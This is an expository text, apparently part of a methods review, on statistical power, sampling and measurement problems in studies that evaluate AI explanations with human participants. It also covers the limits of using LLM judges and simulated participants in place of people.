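*Enhancing Statistical Inference in Psychological Research via Prospective and Retrospective Design Analysis* explains why it is a fallacy to infer that an effect is strong because a small study detected it. This mistake can also lead researchers to make the next study too small. If they take an estimated difference of 0.80 at face value, they will recruit 26 people per group and have about a 13% chance of detecting the true difference of 0.235. When they fail to detect it, they may conclude that the effect has disappeared, when in fact the first estimate was too high.

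*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that these two measures don't help researchers design studies or interpret results, and recommends testing whether an effect exceeds a minimum size worth caring about. The measures do have a serious weakness, because they depend on the true effect, which is unknown. If the true difference were 0.80, a study with 12 people per group would have about 50% power and would exaggerate the difference much less. Researchers therefore can't use the table to correct a published result, but it is a good reason to distrust surprisingly large effects from small samples.

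### Many ratings from few people

Researchers can collect many ratings from each person, but people who like one explanation tend to like the next, so the tenth rating from the same person adds less information than the first rating from someone new.

*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of explaining why an AI system had classified a product review as fake or genuine, LLM-generated text and highlighted words in the review. Each of 166 people compared the two for six reviews, on scales from −2 (highlighting much better) to +2 (LLM text much better). The average rating for satisfaction was 1.33, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.26 to 1.39.

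This interval is too narrow because the researchers analysed the 996 answers as if 996 people had each given one. If *m* is the number of answers per person and *r* is the correlation between answers from the same person, the answers are worth only this many independent ones:

effective number = total answers ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

With a correlation of 0.5, the 996 answers carry about as much information as 285 independent ones. Even if each person had given the same answer all six times, there would be 166 independent answers, and the interval would run from 1.17 to 1.49. Treating the answers as independent therefore makes the result look more precise than it is, but the conclusion that people preferred the LLM text still holds.

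How an analysis handles repeated ratings from the same person can matter more when the effect is small. When Truss and colleagues analysed all 1,782 ratings with a model that assumed the text had the same effect on everyone, the gain in perceived understanding was 8.57 standard errors from zero. When they averaged each person's ratings first, it was 5.31, which is still clearly significant. A gain that started at 2.5 standard errors and shrank by the same proportion would no longer be significant.

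### Many people, few texts

Recruiting more people doesn't reduce the error that comes from using only a few texts. In the fake-review experiment, everyone saw the same six reviews. If the preference for LLM text varies between reviews with a standard deviation of half a point, the 95% interval for reviews in general would run from about 0.8 to 1.9, however many people took part. People would still clearly prefer the LLM text, but with the same variation, a smaller average advantage of 0.35 points would be compatible with no advantage.

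A mixed-effects model can take both sources of variation into account. If *x* is 1 when person *i* sees case *j* with an LLM text and 0 when they see it without one, the model is:

rating = β₀ + β₁x + (uᵢ + vᵢx) + (sⱼ + tⱼx) + noise

Here β₁ is the average gain from the text. Some people rate everything generously (uᵢ) and some cases are easy to understand (sⱼ). These differences largely cancel out when everyone sees every case with and without the text. But the text may help some people more than others (vᵢ), and some texts may be better than others (tⱼ). The model estimates how much people and texts vary in these ways and widens the interval for β₁ accordingly. Statisticians call these terms random effects because the model treats the people and texts in the study as samples from larger populations.

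The model can't compensate for the small number of texts in the study. Six texts provide very little information about how much texts vary, so the model's interval is itself uncertain.

Truss and colleagues used fixed effects for their seven scenarios, so their result strictly applies only to those seven. There is little sign that this misled them. The gain in perceived understanding varied between scenarios about as much as it would by chance (the statistic was 5.93, and chance alone would produce about 6). The average gain also stayed between 0.32 and 0.38 points whichever scenario they left out. Still, seven texts from one prompt and one LLM are a small sample of what LLMs can write.

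*The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) used many more texts. The researchers selected 20 explanations from each of five prompts, partly on quality, so the ratings may not reflect what each prompt typically produces. Each of the 234 participants rated eight explanations, for about 19 ratings per text. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) collected fewer ratings per text, with 48 people rating 15 explanations each and at least two people per explanation. Two ratings give little information about any one text, but many texts with a few ratings each usually give a better estimate of an LLM's average quality than a few texts with many ratings.

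A study's statistical power sometimes depends almost entirely on how many explanations it uses. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) tested whether automatic scores for explanations agree with people's ratings. It had 25 or 30 explanations per dataset, so it could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.5 or more. More participants would have made each explanation's average rating more precise, but each dataset would still have had only 25 or 30 points to correlate.

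### Treating ratings as numbers

A five-point scale puts ratings in order, but the steps between them may not be equal. Suppose every reader rates a letter 4, while half rate a chart 5 and the other half rate it 2. The letter has the higher average rating, 4.0 against 3.5. But if readers reserve 5 for something exceptional, so that ratings of 2, 4 and 5 stand for satisfaction levels of 2, 4 and 8, the chart has the higher average satisfaction, 5 against 4. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) shows that averaging ratings can reverse a preference in this way.

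Most researchers treat ordinal ratings as numbers with equal steps between them. Syiem and Velloso (2026), in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*, examined 94 papers from CHI 2024 and found that 319 of 527 statistical tests on ordinal data made this assumption. Of these, 61 were Wilcoxon signed-rank tests, which many researchers consider safe for ordinal data. The test assumes equal steps because it subtracts one rating from another before ranking the differences.

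Syiem and Velloso recommend cumulative link models, which assume that each person has a continuous opinion and that cut-offs divide it into ratings. If 10% of people give a chart a 1 and 15% give it a 2, and opinions follow a bell curve, the first cut-off is 1.28 standard deviations below the mean and the second is 0.67 below. The model then estimates how far an LLM text shifts opinion. If it shifts everyone up by half a standard deviation, the share of 1s and 2s falls from 25% to 12%.

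This matters most when researchers compare groups that start at different levels. Suppose an LLM text improves everyone's opinion by half a standard deviation, and the cut-offs between ratings on a five-point scale are 0.5 and 1.5 standard deviations either side of the midpoint. A group that starts with an average rating of 3.0 will gain 0.48 points. A group that starts at 4.3 will gain only 0.30, because many of its members had already chosen 5. Researchers using an ordinary analysis would conclude that the text helped the first group more.

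A cumulative link model would avoid this mistake if its assumptions were right, for instance that both groups use the same cut-offs between ratings. But 12 people provide little data for fitting the model, since some ratings may have no responses.

### Many tests and one opinion

Small studies often measure many outcomes. If a researcher runs 20 independent tests at the 5% threshold and no real effects exist, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results.

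Truss and colleagues corrected for the number of tests when they looked for people who benefited more than others. Frequent AI users seemed to gain more in perceived understanding (p = 0.020), but this difference was not significant after correction (p = 0.054). People with more education had a larger gain in trust, which remained significant (p = 0.014 before correction, 0.038 after). But as with the result for AI use and trust, allowing for differences between people would raise the uncorrected p-value to roughly 0.13, so correcting for the number of tests does not fix other problems in the analysis.

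Naveed and colleagues measured six qualities, among them understandability, satisfaction and trust, and LLM text did better on all six, even after a Bonferroni correction. But satisfaction and understandability correlated at about 0.99, and trust and decision support at 0.96, so most of the scales seem to have measured one general opinion rather than separate qualities. The researchers acknowledge the overlap and treat differences between the qualities as provisional.

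Stricter thresholds also make the winner's curse worse, as *The relation between statistical power and inference in fMRI* points out for brain imaging. With 12 people per group, a Bonferroni correction for six tests raises the smallest significant difference from 0.80 to 1.08 standard deviations. There would be fewer false positives, but the real effects that reached significance would be overestimated even more.

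### Whoever is available

A convenience sample consists of people who are easy to recruit. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) recruited 129 undergraduates at two American universities through class announcements. Each participant looked for errors in LLM solutions to grade-school mathematics problems, presented in one of four formats. The experiment can show which format works best for students like these, but children learning the material might respond differently.

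A larger convenience sample has the same bias as a smaller one. If students gain 0.2 points more from a text than loan applicants would, the average gain among 10,000 students will be 0.2 points too high for loan applicants, with a very narrow confidence interval around the wrong number. Recruitment filters can help, but they don't always work. Five participants in the study by Truss and colleagues reported having a doctorate, which should have ruled them out.

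Before their experiment, Naveed and colleagues interviewed ten people about how they spot fake reviews and built the answers into the LLM's prompt. The explanations were for ordinary shoppers, but all ten interviewees had a degree and seven came from computing or related fields. The researchers argue that the high ratings show that the interviews captured the essentials. But the experiment compared the LLM text only with highlighted words, so an LLM without the interview findings might have done just as well.

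### What a small study is good for

Some stakeholder groups are small enough to survey in full. If a bank wants to know which explanation format its 12 loan officers prefer, it can ask all of them and doesn't need a power calculation based on sampling from a larger population. It would need one if it wanted to use the results to advise other banks. In medicine, specialists are scarce and expensive, which is one reason researchers have tried simulated participants.

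Small studies can detect large effects. A study in which twelve people each see both versions of an explanation has 80% power to detect a gain of about 0.9 standard deviations. That would be enough to detect the effect of some rewritten medical reports, which raised lay readers' perceived understanding by about two points on a five-point scale.

Early in a design, the aim is usually to find problems. If a misleading sentence trips up 30% of readers, the chance that at least one of five readers stumbles over it is:

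1 − 0.7⁵ = 83%

A team that sees readers misunderstand a sentence can rewrite it without knowing whether 20% or 40% of all readers would misunderstand it. Five readers are much less likely to reveal rare problems, and would miss one that affects 5% of people about three times out of four. A small sample also can't show that a text is safe. Even if none of ten readers misunderstands a letter, the data are compatible with up to 26% of all readers doing so.

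Studies that interview people about their reasons can also use small samples. Researchers often stop when new interviews no longer bring up new ideas, a point called saturation. Peters and Carman accept saturation as a justification for a sample size, but it is a valid one only if researchers say how they decided they had reached it.

Teachers often can't choose how many people take part in a study. In *Do AI assistants help students write formal specifications?* (2025), classes were small and unlikely to grow, so the researchers ran the study twice and relied on trends that appeared both times. This protects against flukes, but requiring significance in both runs would make real effects easy to miss. If each run has 40% power, both will detect a real effect only 16% of the time, whereas a single analysis of the combined data would detect it about 68% of the time.

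### What the remedies can repair

Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data. This makes it harder to try several analyses and report only the one that worked, and makes unpublished failures easier to spot. But it doesn't add participants, and it can commit researchers to a flawed analysis. Truss and colleagues preregistered a model that assumed the text affected everyone equally, and reported a more cautious version as an additional check.

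A more reliable measure can partly make up for a small sample, provided it measures the right thing. *Clarifying the reliability paradox* explains that unreliable measures make differences between groups look smaller than they are. If switching from one rating to a three-item scale raised the reliability of the gain from 0.5 to 0.75, comparing two groups would take about 191 people per group instead of 286.

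Confidence intervals show how uncertain a study's estimate is. With 12 people per group, an interval for the difference between two groups' gains extends about 0.8 standard deviations either way, which is too wide to support a claim that the groups are alike. Looking only at significant results makes intervals less reliable too. *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (2020) shows that when power is below 50%, the intervals around significant results miss the true value too often. In the example with 12 people per group, the 95% intervals of teams with significant results would contain the true difference only about 66% of the time.

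An equivalence test, like the one for satisfaction in the Social Security experiment, lets researchers argue that two groups respond alike. They should choose in advance the largest difference they would consider unimportant. The test still requires a large sample. Showing that two groups' gains differ by less than 0.235 standard deviations takes about 310 people per group, even if the gains are identical.

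Partial pooling helps when a study has several groups and some are tiny. It moves each group's estimate towards the average of all groups, and moves uncertain estimates furthest:

pooled estimate = w × group's own gain + (1 − w) × average gain

w = τ² ÷ (τ² + SE²)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true gains between groups, and SE is the standard error of the group's own estimate. Suppose the average gain across a bank's stakeholder groups is 0.35 points and τ is 0.2. Six auditors gain an average of 1.00 point, with a standard error of 0.4. Their own estimate gets a weight *w* of 0.2, so their pooled estimate is 0.48. A hundred applicants gain an average of 0.30 points, with a standard error of 0.1. Their weight is 0.8, so their estimate moves only to 0.31.

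Partial pooling counteracts exaggerated estimates from small groups. If the auditors' large gain was mostly luck, the pooled estimate of 0.48 is a much better guess. But if auditors benefit far more than anyone else, partial pooling will understate the difference until more of them take part. The method also depends on τ, the spread of true effects across groups, and three or four groups are too few to estimate it well.

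Research teams that can't recruit enough people on their own can use a shared protocol and pool their results. If 12 hospitals each tested 24 specialists with the same texts and questions, they would have 288 specialists, enough to compare with an equally large group of patients. But any flaw in the shared texts or questions would affect all the results, so the hospitals should also vary the texts.

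Many existing studies leave out basic information, which makes them harder to combine. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) examined experiments in which people rated the output of language systems and found that 34% did not report the number of ratings per item and 28% did not report the number of raters.

Researchers can easily narrow their claims. Peters and Carman would change "People prefer item-centric but not user-centric or socio-centric explanations" to begin "Participants preferred". This is more accurate, but a bank choosing a letter for 50,000 applicants has to generalise from some group of people, and the past tense doesn't help it decide how far. Peters and Carman also recommend that researchers state which people a result should apply to, and why. The statement would help the bank most if it also covered which texts the result should apply to.

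## Language models standing in for participants

Specialists are hard to recruit, so some researchers have a language model read the explanations instead. An LLM judge grades each explanation against a rubric, a written list of criteria. A simulated participant is an LLM that answers a questionnaire in the role of, say, a developer, a clinician or a lay user. Any qualified reader can check a judge's grade against the text, but a simulated rating is a claim about how a group of people would respond, so only those people can confirm it.

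### Grading against a rubric

In *T-FIX*, Havaldar, You and colleagues (2025) had an LLM draft criteria for seven tasks in medicine, cosmology and psychology, then asked ten experts to correct them. One criterion for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, is that patients over 65 deteriorate faster and are more likely to die. GPT-5-mini splits an explanation into separate claims, discards any that the patient's data don't support, and compares the rest with the criteria. A claim scores 1 for a complete match, 0.5 for a partial match, and 0 if it doesn't match or was discarded. The explanation's score is the average, so two complete matches, one partial match and one invented symptom give (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0) ÷ 4, or about 0.63.

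The experts do their work once, and the LLM can then grade any number of new explanations. But the score doesn't penalise omissions because it is an average over the claims in the text, so an explanation that makes one good point and leaves out everything else can score 1.

Doctoral students in machine learning checked the LLM's work on 35 explanations. The experts reviewed 10 to 20 per task and largely agreed with the grades. They also left about 90% of the drafted criteria unchanged. The drafts may have been good, or the experts may have found it easier to approve a list than to notice what was missing from it. Either way, a high score means an explanation uses the kind of reasoning experts endorse. Havaldar and colleagues leave it to future studies to test whether such explanations improve practitioners' decisions.

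### From a persona prompt to a panel

A persona is a role description in a prompt. One in *XAI-Arena* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) begins "You are an end user with no technical background". The rest of the prompt contains the case, the explanation and the questions. Researchers often run such a prompt many times, sometimes with the cases in a different order. They then average the runs or treat each as a separate participant.

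A thousand runs of one model are not a thousand people, because every run shares the model's errors. Let *b* be the gap between the model's average rating and the real group's, and *s* the standard deviation between runs. With *n* runs:

typical error = √(b² + s² ÷ n)

Suppose a model rates a loan letter 0.4 points higher on average than real applicants do, and its ratings have a standard deviation of 0.3 points across runs. The typical error of the model's average is 0.41 points with ten runs and still 0.40 with a thousand, even though the 95% confidence interval narrows to ±0.02 points. If real applicants' ratings have a standard deviation of one point, the average from seven randomly chosen applicants would typically be more accurate than the average from any number of model runs.

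Raising the temperature makes the runs differ more, but the extra variation comes from random word choice rather than differences between people's experiences. Researchers can also vary the persona's age, education or job, but the ratings then reflect the model's learned associations with those traits, which may be stereotypes.

The order of the options can affect an LLM's choice more than their content does. Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026), in *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems*, had LLMs choose between ways of running an emergency department from the perspective of patients, physicians or operations staff. The choices depended largely on which option came first. Waiting times and opening hours helped predict the choices in only two of six combinations of model and role. Showing each pair in both orders would cancel this effect, but a model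 with no other basis for choosing would then split its choices evenly, which would not show that patients are indifferent.

Discussion between personas can distort the differences between their roles. In a second experiment by Boresta and colleagues, three personas rated the importance of waiting time, idle time and overtime at a clinic, then revised their ratings after seeing one another's. This sometimes erased or reversed these differences, while simple averaging preserved them. The model in that experiment had only 4 billion parameters, so larger ones might do better. The researchers did not compare any of the personas with real stakeholders.

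### Thirty-eight people and thirty-eight runs

*Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 38 people with 38 runs each of GPT-4o and a small model from Mistral. The people and models used flower measurements to tell two species of iris apart. They received LIME scores, similar flowers from the training data, or no explanation. They also rated five statements, such as "I trust this explanation to guide my decision-making process".

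People and both models rated the explanations above having none, but choosing between two real explanations is a harder test. GPT-4o's ratings of the LIME scores and the similar flowers differed significantly on understandability, satisfaction, completeness and usefulness, while people's ratings did not differ significantly on any of the four. A researcher who relied on GPT-4o would have concluded that one explanation was better when people showed no clear preference.

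One reason is that GPT-4o's runs hardly varied. The F statistic for understandability, which compares the differences between conditions with the variation within them, was 22.86 for people and 5,385 for GPT-4o. Even if GPT-4o's average ratings differed twice as much between conditions as people's did, the standard deviation of its runs would have been only about an eighth of theirs. With so little variation, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant.

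GPT-4o's accuracy was also uninformative. People's accuracy differed significantly with and without an explanation, but GPT-4o's did not. Its F statistic was 1.00, the value produced when 113 of the 114 scores are identical and one is different. GPT-4o probably didn't need the explanations, since the prompt gave the average measurements of both species and the iris data is a standard teaching example. If an LLM can already do a task, its accuracy doesn't show whether an explanation would help people who need one.

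Wang and colleagues conclude that LLM judges are not ready to replace people. Of the 38 people in their sample, 32 had a master's degree or a doctorate, so even perfect agreement between them and the LLM judges would have been weak evidence about lay readers.

### Replicating a human experiment

Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, tried to reproduce a published experiment by Lenart Celar and Ruth Byrne. The original participants read explanations of an AI system's decisions on either a familiar topic, whether someone was over the alcohol limit for driving, or an unfamiliar one, whether an unknown chemical was safe. Some explanations were causal, giving the reason for a decision, and others were counterfactual. Participants rated how helpful the explanations were, predicted the system's decisions in new cases, and said how confident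 they were.

The researchers gave the same tasks to seven LLMs. For each of the three measures, they tested whether the type of explanation mattered, whether familiarity mattered, and whether the two interacted. The best models, Qwen 2 72B and GPT-4o mini, matched the human result in six of these nine tests. The models did best on predictions and worst on confidence. The smaller Llama 3 model matched people better than the larger one, so size did not reliably predict how well a model matched people.

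Chance alone could produce six matches out of nine. If a model had a 50% chance of matching each test, it would match at least six 25% of the time, and the best of seven independent models would do so 87% of the time. A 50% chance is probably too high, since an effect can go in either direction or be absent. With a one-in-three chance of matching each test, the figures are 4% and 26%.

Averaging several runs into one simulated participant brought the results closer to the human ones in 11 of 14 comparisons and made no difference in the other three. But averaging also removes variation, by an amount that depends on how many runs the researchers average, so a significance test on the averages doesn't have its usual meaning. Celar and Byrne published their study in 2023, so the models may also have seen it during training, as Bombassei De Bona and colleagues acknowledge. If so, the models may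 have reproduced its results from training rather than predicted them.

### Personas that shift the ratings

Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues used personas on a much larger scale. They had GPT-5.4 take the roles of a developer, a data scientist, a manager and an end user, and rate the output of SHAP, LIME and three other explanation methods on eight qualities. The explanations were lists of scores or changes, not LLM-written prose. The main analysis covers 9,988 sets of ratings on seven-point scales.

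The persona accounted for 71% of the variation in ratings of simplicity and 60% for clarity, but only 7% for faithfulness and 4% for transparency. The developer persona rated simplicity 1.84 points higher than the end-user persona did. If the ratings are normally distributed, a random developer rating would be higher than a random end-user rating about 98% of the time. Real groups are rarely so uniform. For example, the experts who rated lifestyle advice for cancer patients disagreed with one another.

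The wording of the personas may have produced much of this pattern. The end-user prompt includes the sentence "You just want a clear, simple explanation", which names two of the qualities whose ratings shifted most. The ratings show that GPT-5.4 responds to such an instruction, but not how far real end users would agree with the model.

Faithfulness ratings hardly changed, which makes sense because an explanation doesn't become less faithful when a lay person reads it. But GPT-5.4 had little basis for judging faithfulness. The prompt included the names of the explanation method and the type of model, but GPT-5.4 didn't see the model's internal workings. It rated SHAP 2.23 points above LIME, and it rated explanations of logistic regression, a simple and well-understood model, above those of the other models. These ratings could reflect textbook descriptions of the methods.

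The researchers also removed the inputs that each explanation ranked highest and measured how much the model's output changed. The size of this change had almost no correlation with rated faithfulness (−0.13). The ratings correlated strongly with how stable the explanations were under small changes to the input, though the researchers note that this may partly reflect the general difference between SHAP and LIME. They could test whether the methods' reputations influenced the ratings by swapping the method names in the prompt and keeping the scores the same.

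To validate GPT-5.4's ratings, Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues recruited 48 people online and compared their average ratings with the model's for four text explanations of one case. The correlation across all 32 combinations of explanation and quality was 0.69. But the analysis pooled all participants and all personas, so it did not test whether the personas differ as real groups do.

Pooling the qualities is also a problem, because a judge that gave every explanation the same scores, higher for clarity than for actionability, could still correlate well with people. In the full set of ratings, GPT-5.4 gave an average of 5.70 for clarity and 2.89 for actionability. Within a single quality, the correlation ranged from 1.00 for simplicity to −0.89 for actionability, but both figures are unreliable because each is based on only four explanations.

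GPT-5.4's ratings differed from people's average rating by 0.87 points on average. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the average of two randomly chosen participants' ratings would have been about as close. Ratings also depend on which model is used. Ratings of overall understandability correlated at 0.67 between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, but at −0.02 between Claude and Mistral Small 4.

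### "Lay relevancy" without lay readers

In *From XAI to Stories*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) used LLM judges to find out what makes an explanation good. They generated 660 explanations of forecasts of one French household's weekly electricity use, varying the forecasting model, the feature attributions (SHAP, LIME or none), the prompt and the LLM that wrote the text. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 scored each text from 1 to 5 on four scales. The table shows how much of the variation in scores two of these choices explained.

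| Score | Choice of LLM | Feature attributions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20% | Under 1% |
| Lay relevancy | 25% | Under 1% |
| Expert relevancy | 50% | 2% |
| Helpfulness | 38% | Under 1% |

The choice of LLM clearly affected these judges' assessments more, but the size of each share depends on which options the researchers included. The LLMs ranged from Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, to DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion, and three models of similar ability would have accounted for a smaller share.

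DeepSeek-R1 was both a judge and the highest-scoring writer. LLM judges tend to rate their own text higher, and averaging two judges' scores only halves this bias. DeepSeek-R1's texts beat GPT-4o's by 0.51 points on lay relevancy, so for self-preference to explain the whole gap, DeepSeek-R1 would have had to overrate its own texts by about one point. That seems a lot, but the researchers could check by reporting each judge's scores separately.

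The rubric also made attributions less likely to affect the scores. Judges were instructed not to mark a text down on accuracy for omitting information its writer had never received, so a text written without attributions could get full marks for accuracy without identifying what drove the forecast.

To score lay relevancy, each LLM judge was told that it was a non-technical user and asked whether the text helped it understand and trust the prediction. The average was 4.32 with SHAP and 4.31 with either LIME or no attributions. Lukassen and colleagues link these near-identical scores to research in which lay people struggled to interpret attributions, but no lay people took part in their own study. The writers without attributions still received the household's recent usage and the week of the year, which is enough to suggest plausible reasons for a forecast. Neither a lay reader nor an LLM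 playing one could tell whether those were the real reasons.

The score is best read as two LLMs' prediction of what would suit a lay reader, based on features such as plain wording and a clear reason. The prediction might be good. Researchers could test it by showing householders a sample of the texts, asking them what would have lowered the forecast, and checking whether texts with higher scores led to more correct answers.

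### What would validate a stand-in

A language model standing in for participants is useful for comparing explanations only if its responses show the same differences between explanations as people's responses do, within each stakeholder group. Its overall agreement with people can be high even when it shows none of these differences, as in the following invented ratings of two loan letters.

| Rater | Letter A | Letter B | Preferred |
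|---|---|---|---|
| Real applicants | 2.9 | 2.5 | A |
| Applicant persona | 2.4 | 2.7 | B |
| Real loan officers | 4.2 | 4.5 | B |
| Loan-officer persona | 4.6 | 4.3 | A |

The correlation between the real and simulated ratings is 0.93 because the model correctly predicts that loan officers find such letters easier than applicants do. Yet its ratings favor the wrong letter for both groups. Researchers should therefore check how well the simulated difference between the ratings of letters A and B matches the real difference, separately for applicants and officers.

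Studies that compare a model's ratings with people's need many explanations. With four explanations, an observed correlation of 0.6 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.85 to 0.99. With 50, the interval runs from 0.39 to 0.75. Some explanations should contain planted errors or be placebos, since a model that rewards only fluent writing would agree with people on most ordinary explanations.

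A test of whether a model can stand in for participants has to use material that is new both to the model and to the researchers who tuned the prompt. The human ratings should come from a study that was still unpublished when the model was trained. A second sample from the same group would then show how much agreement is possible, and a simple measure such as text length would show how much can be reached without simulating participants.

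Even if a language model passed such a test for ratings, researchers would have to show separately that it makes the same mistakes as real readers before using it in place of participants to measure comprehension or behaviour.

### Screening drafts or replacing people

Screening requires much less of an LLM judge. Suppose a bank has five drafts of a letter, and choosing the one applicants would like best gains 0.58 points over a random pick, as in the earlier example. If the judge's scores correlate with applicants' at 0.5, choosing the draft it scores highest gains about half of that, 0.29 points. With no correlation, the judge's choice would be no worse on average than a random pick, but with a negative correlation it would be worse.

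The bank still has to test the winning draft on people. The LLM judge's score for that draft is biased upwards, because the bank chose it for its high score. LLMs are also more dependable at checking facts, such as whether each number and direction in a letter matches the SHAP scores, than at predicting how applicants will react.

Simulated participants can help with a pilot, for instance by showing that a question can be read in two ways. They are a poor basis for planning the sample size. If simulated ratings have an eighth of the real standard deviation, the calculated sample size will be a sixty-fourth of what it should be, so a study that needs 128 participants would seem to need two.

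Replacing participants is most tempting when researchers could not otherwise run a study, such as when the participants are rare specialists or the explanation changes every week. A simulated result may then be better than a designer's guess, provided researchers report it as a prediction. But even experts can misjudge readers, as the radiologists who reviewed ChatGPT's report summaries seem to have done. An LLM may make the same kind of mistake, and researchers would need to ask patients to discover it.

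Researchers can also combine the two sources. Suppose an LLM rates 1,000 letters and applicants rate a random 50 of them:

corrected average = LLM's average for all 1,000 + average of (applicants' rating − LLM's rating) for the 50

The correction removes the error that all the LLM's runs share. If the LLM's ratings are suitably weighted and have a correlation of *r* with applicants' ratings across letters, the 50 letters provide about as much information as 50 ÷ (1 − *r*²) letters would without the LLM. That is 67 letters if *r* is 0.5 and 139 if it is 0.8. The bank would need a separate correction for loan officers, since a model that overrates letters for one group may underrate them for another.
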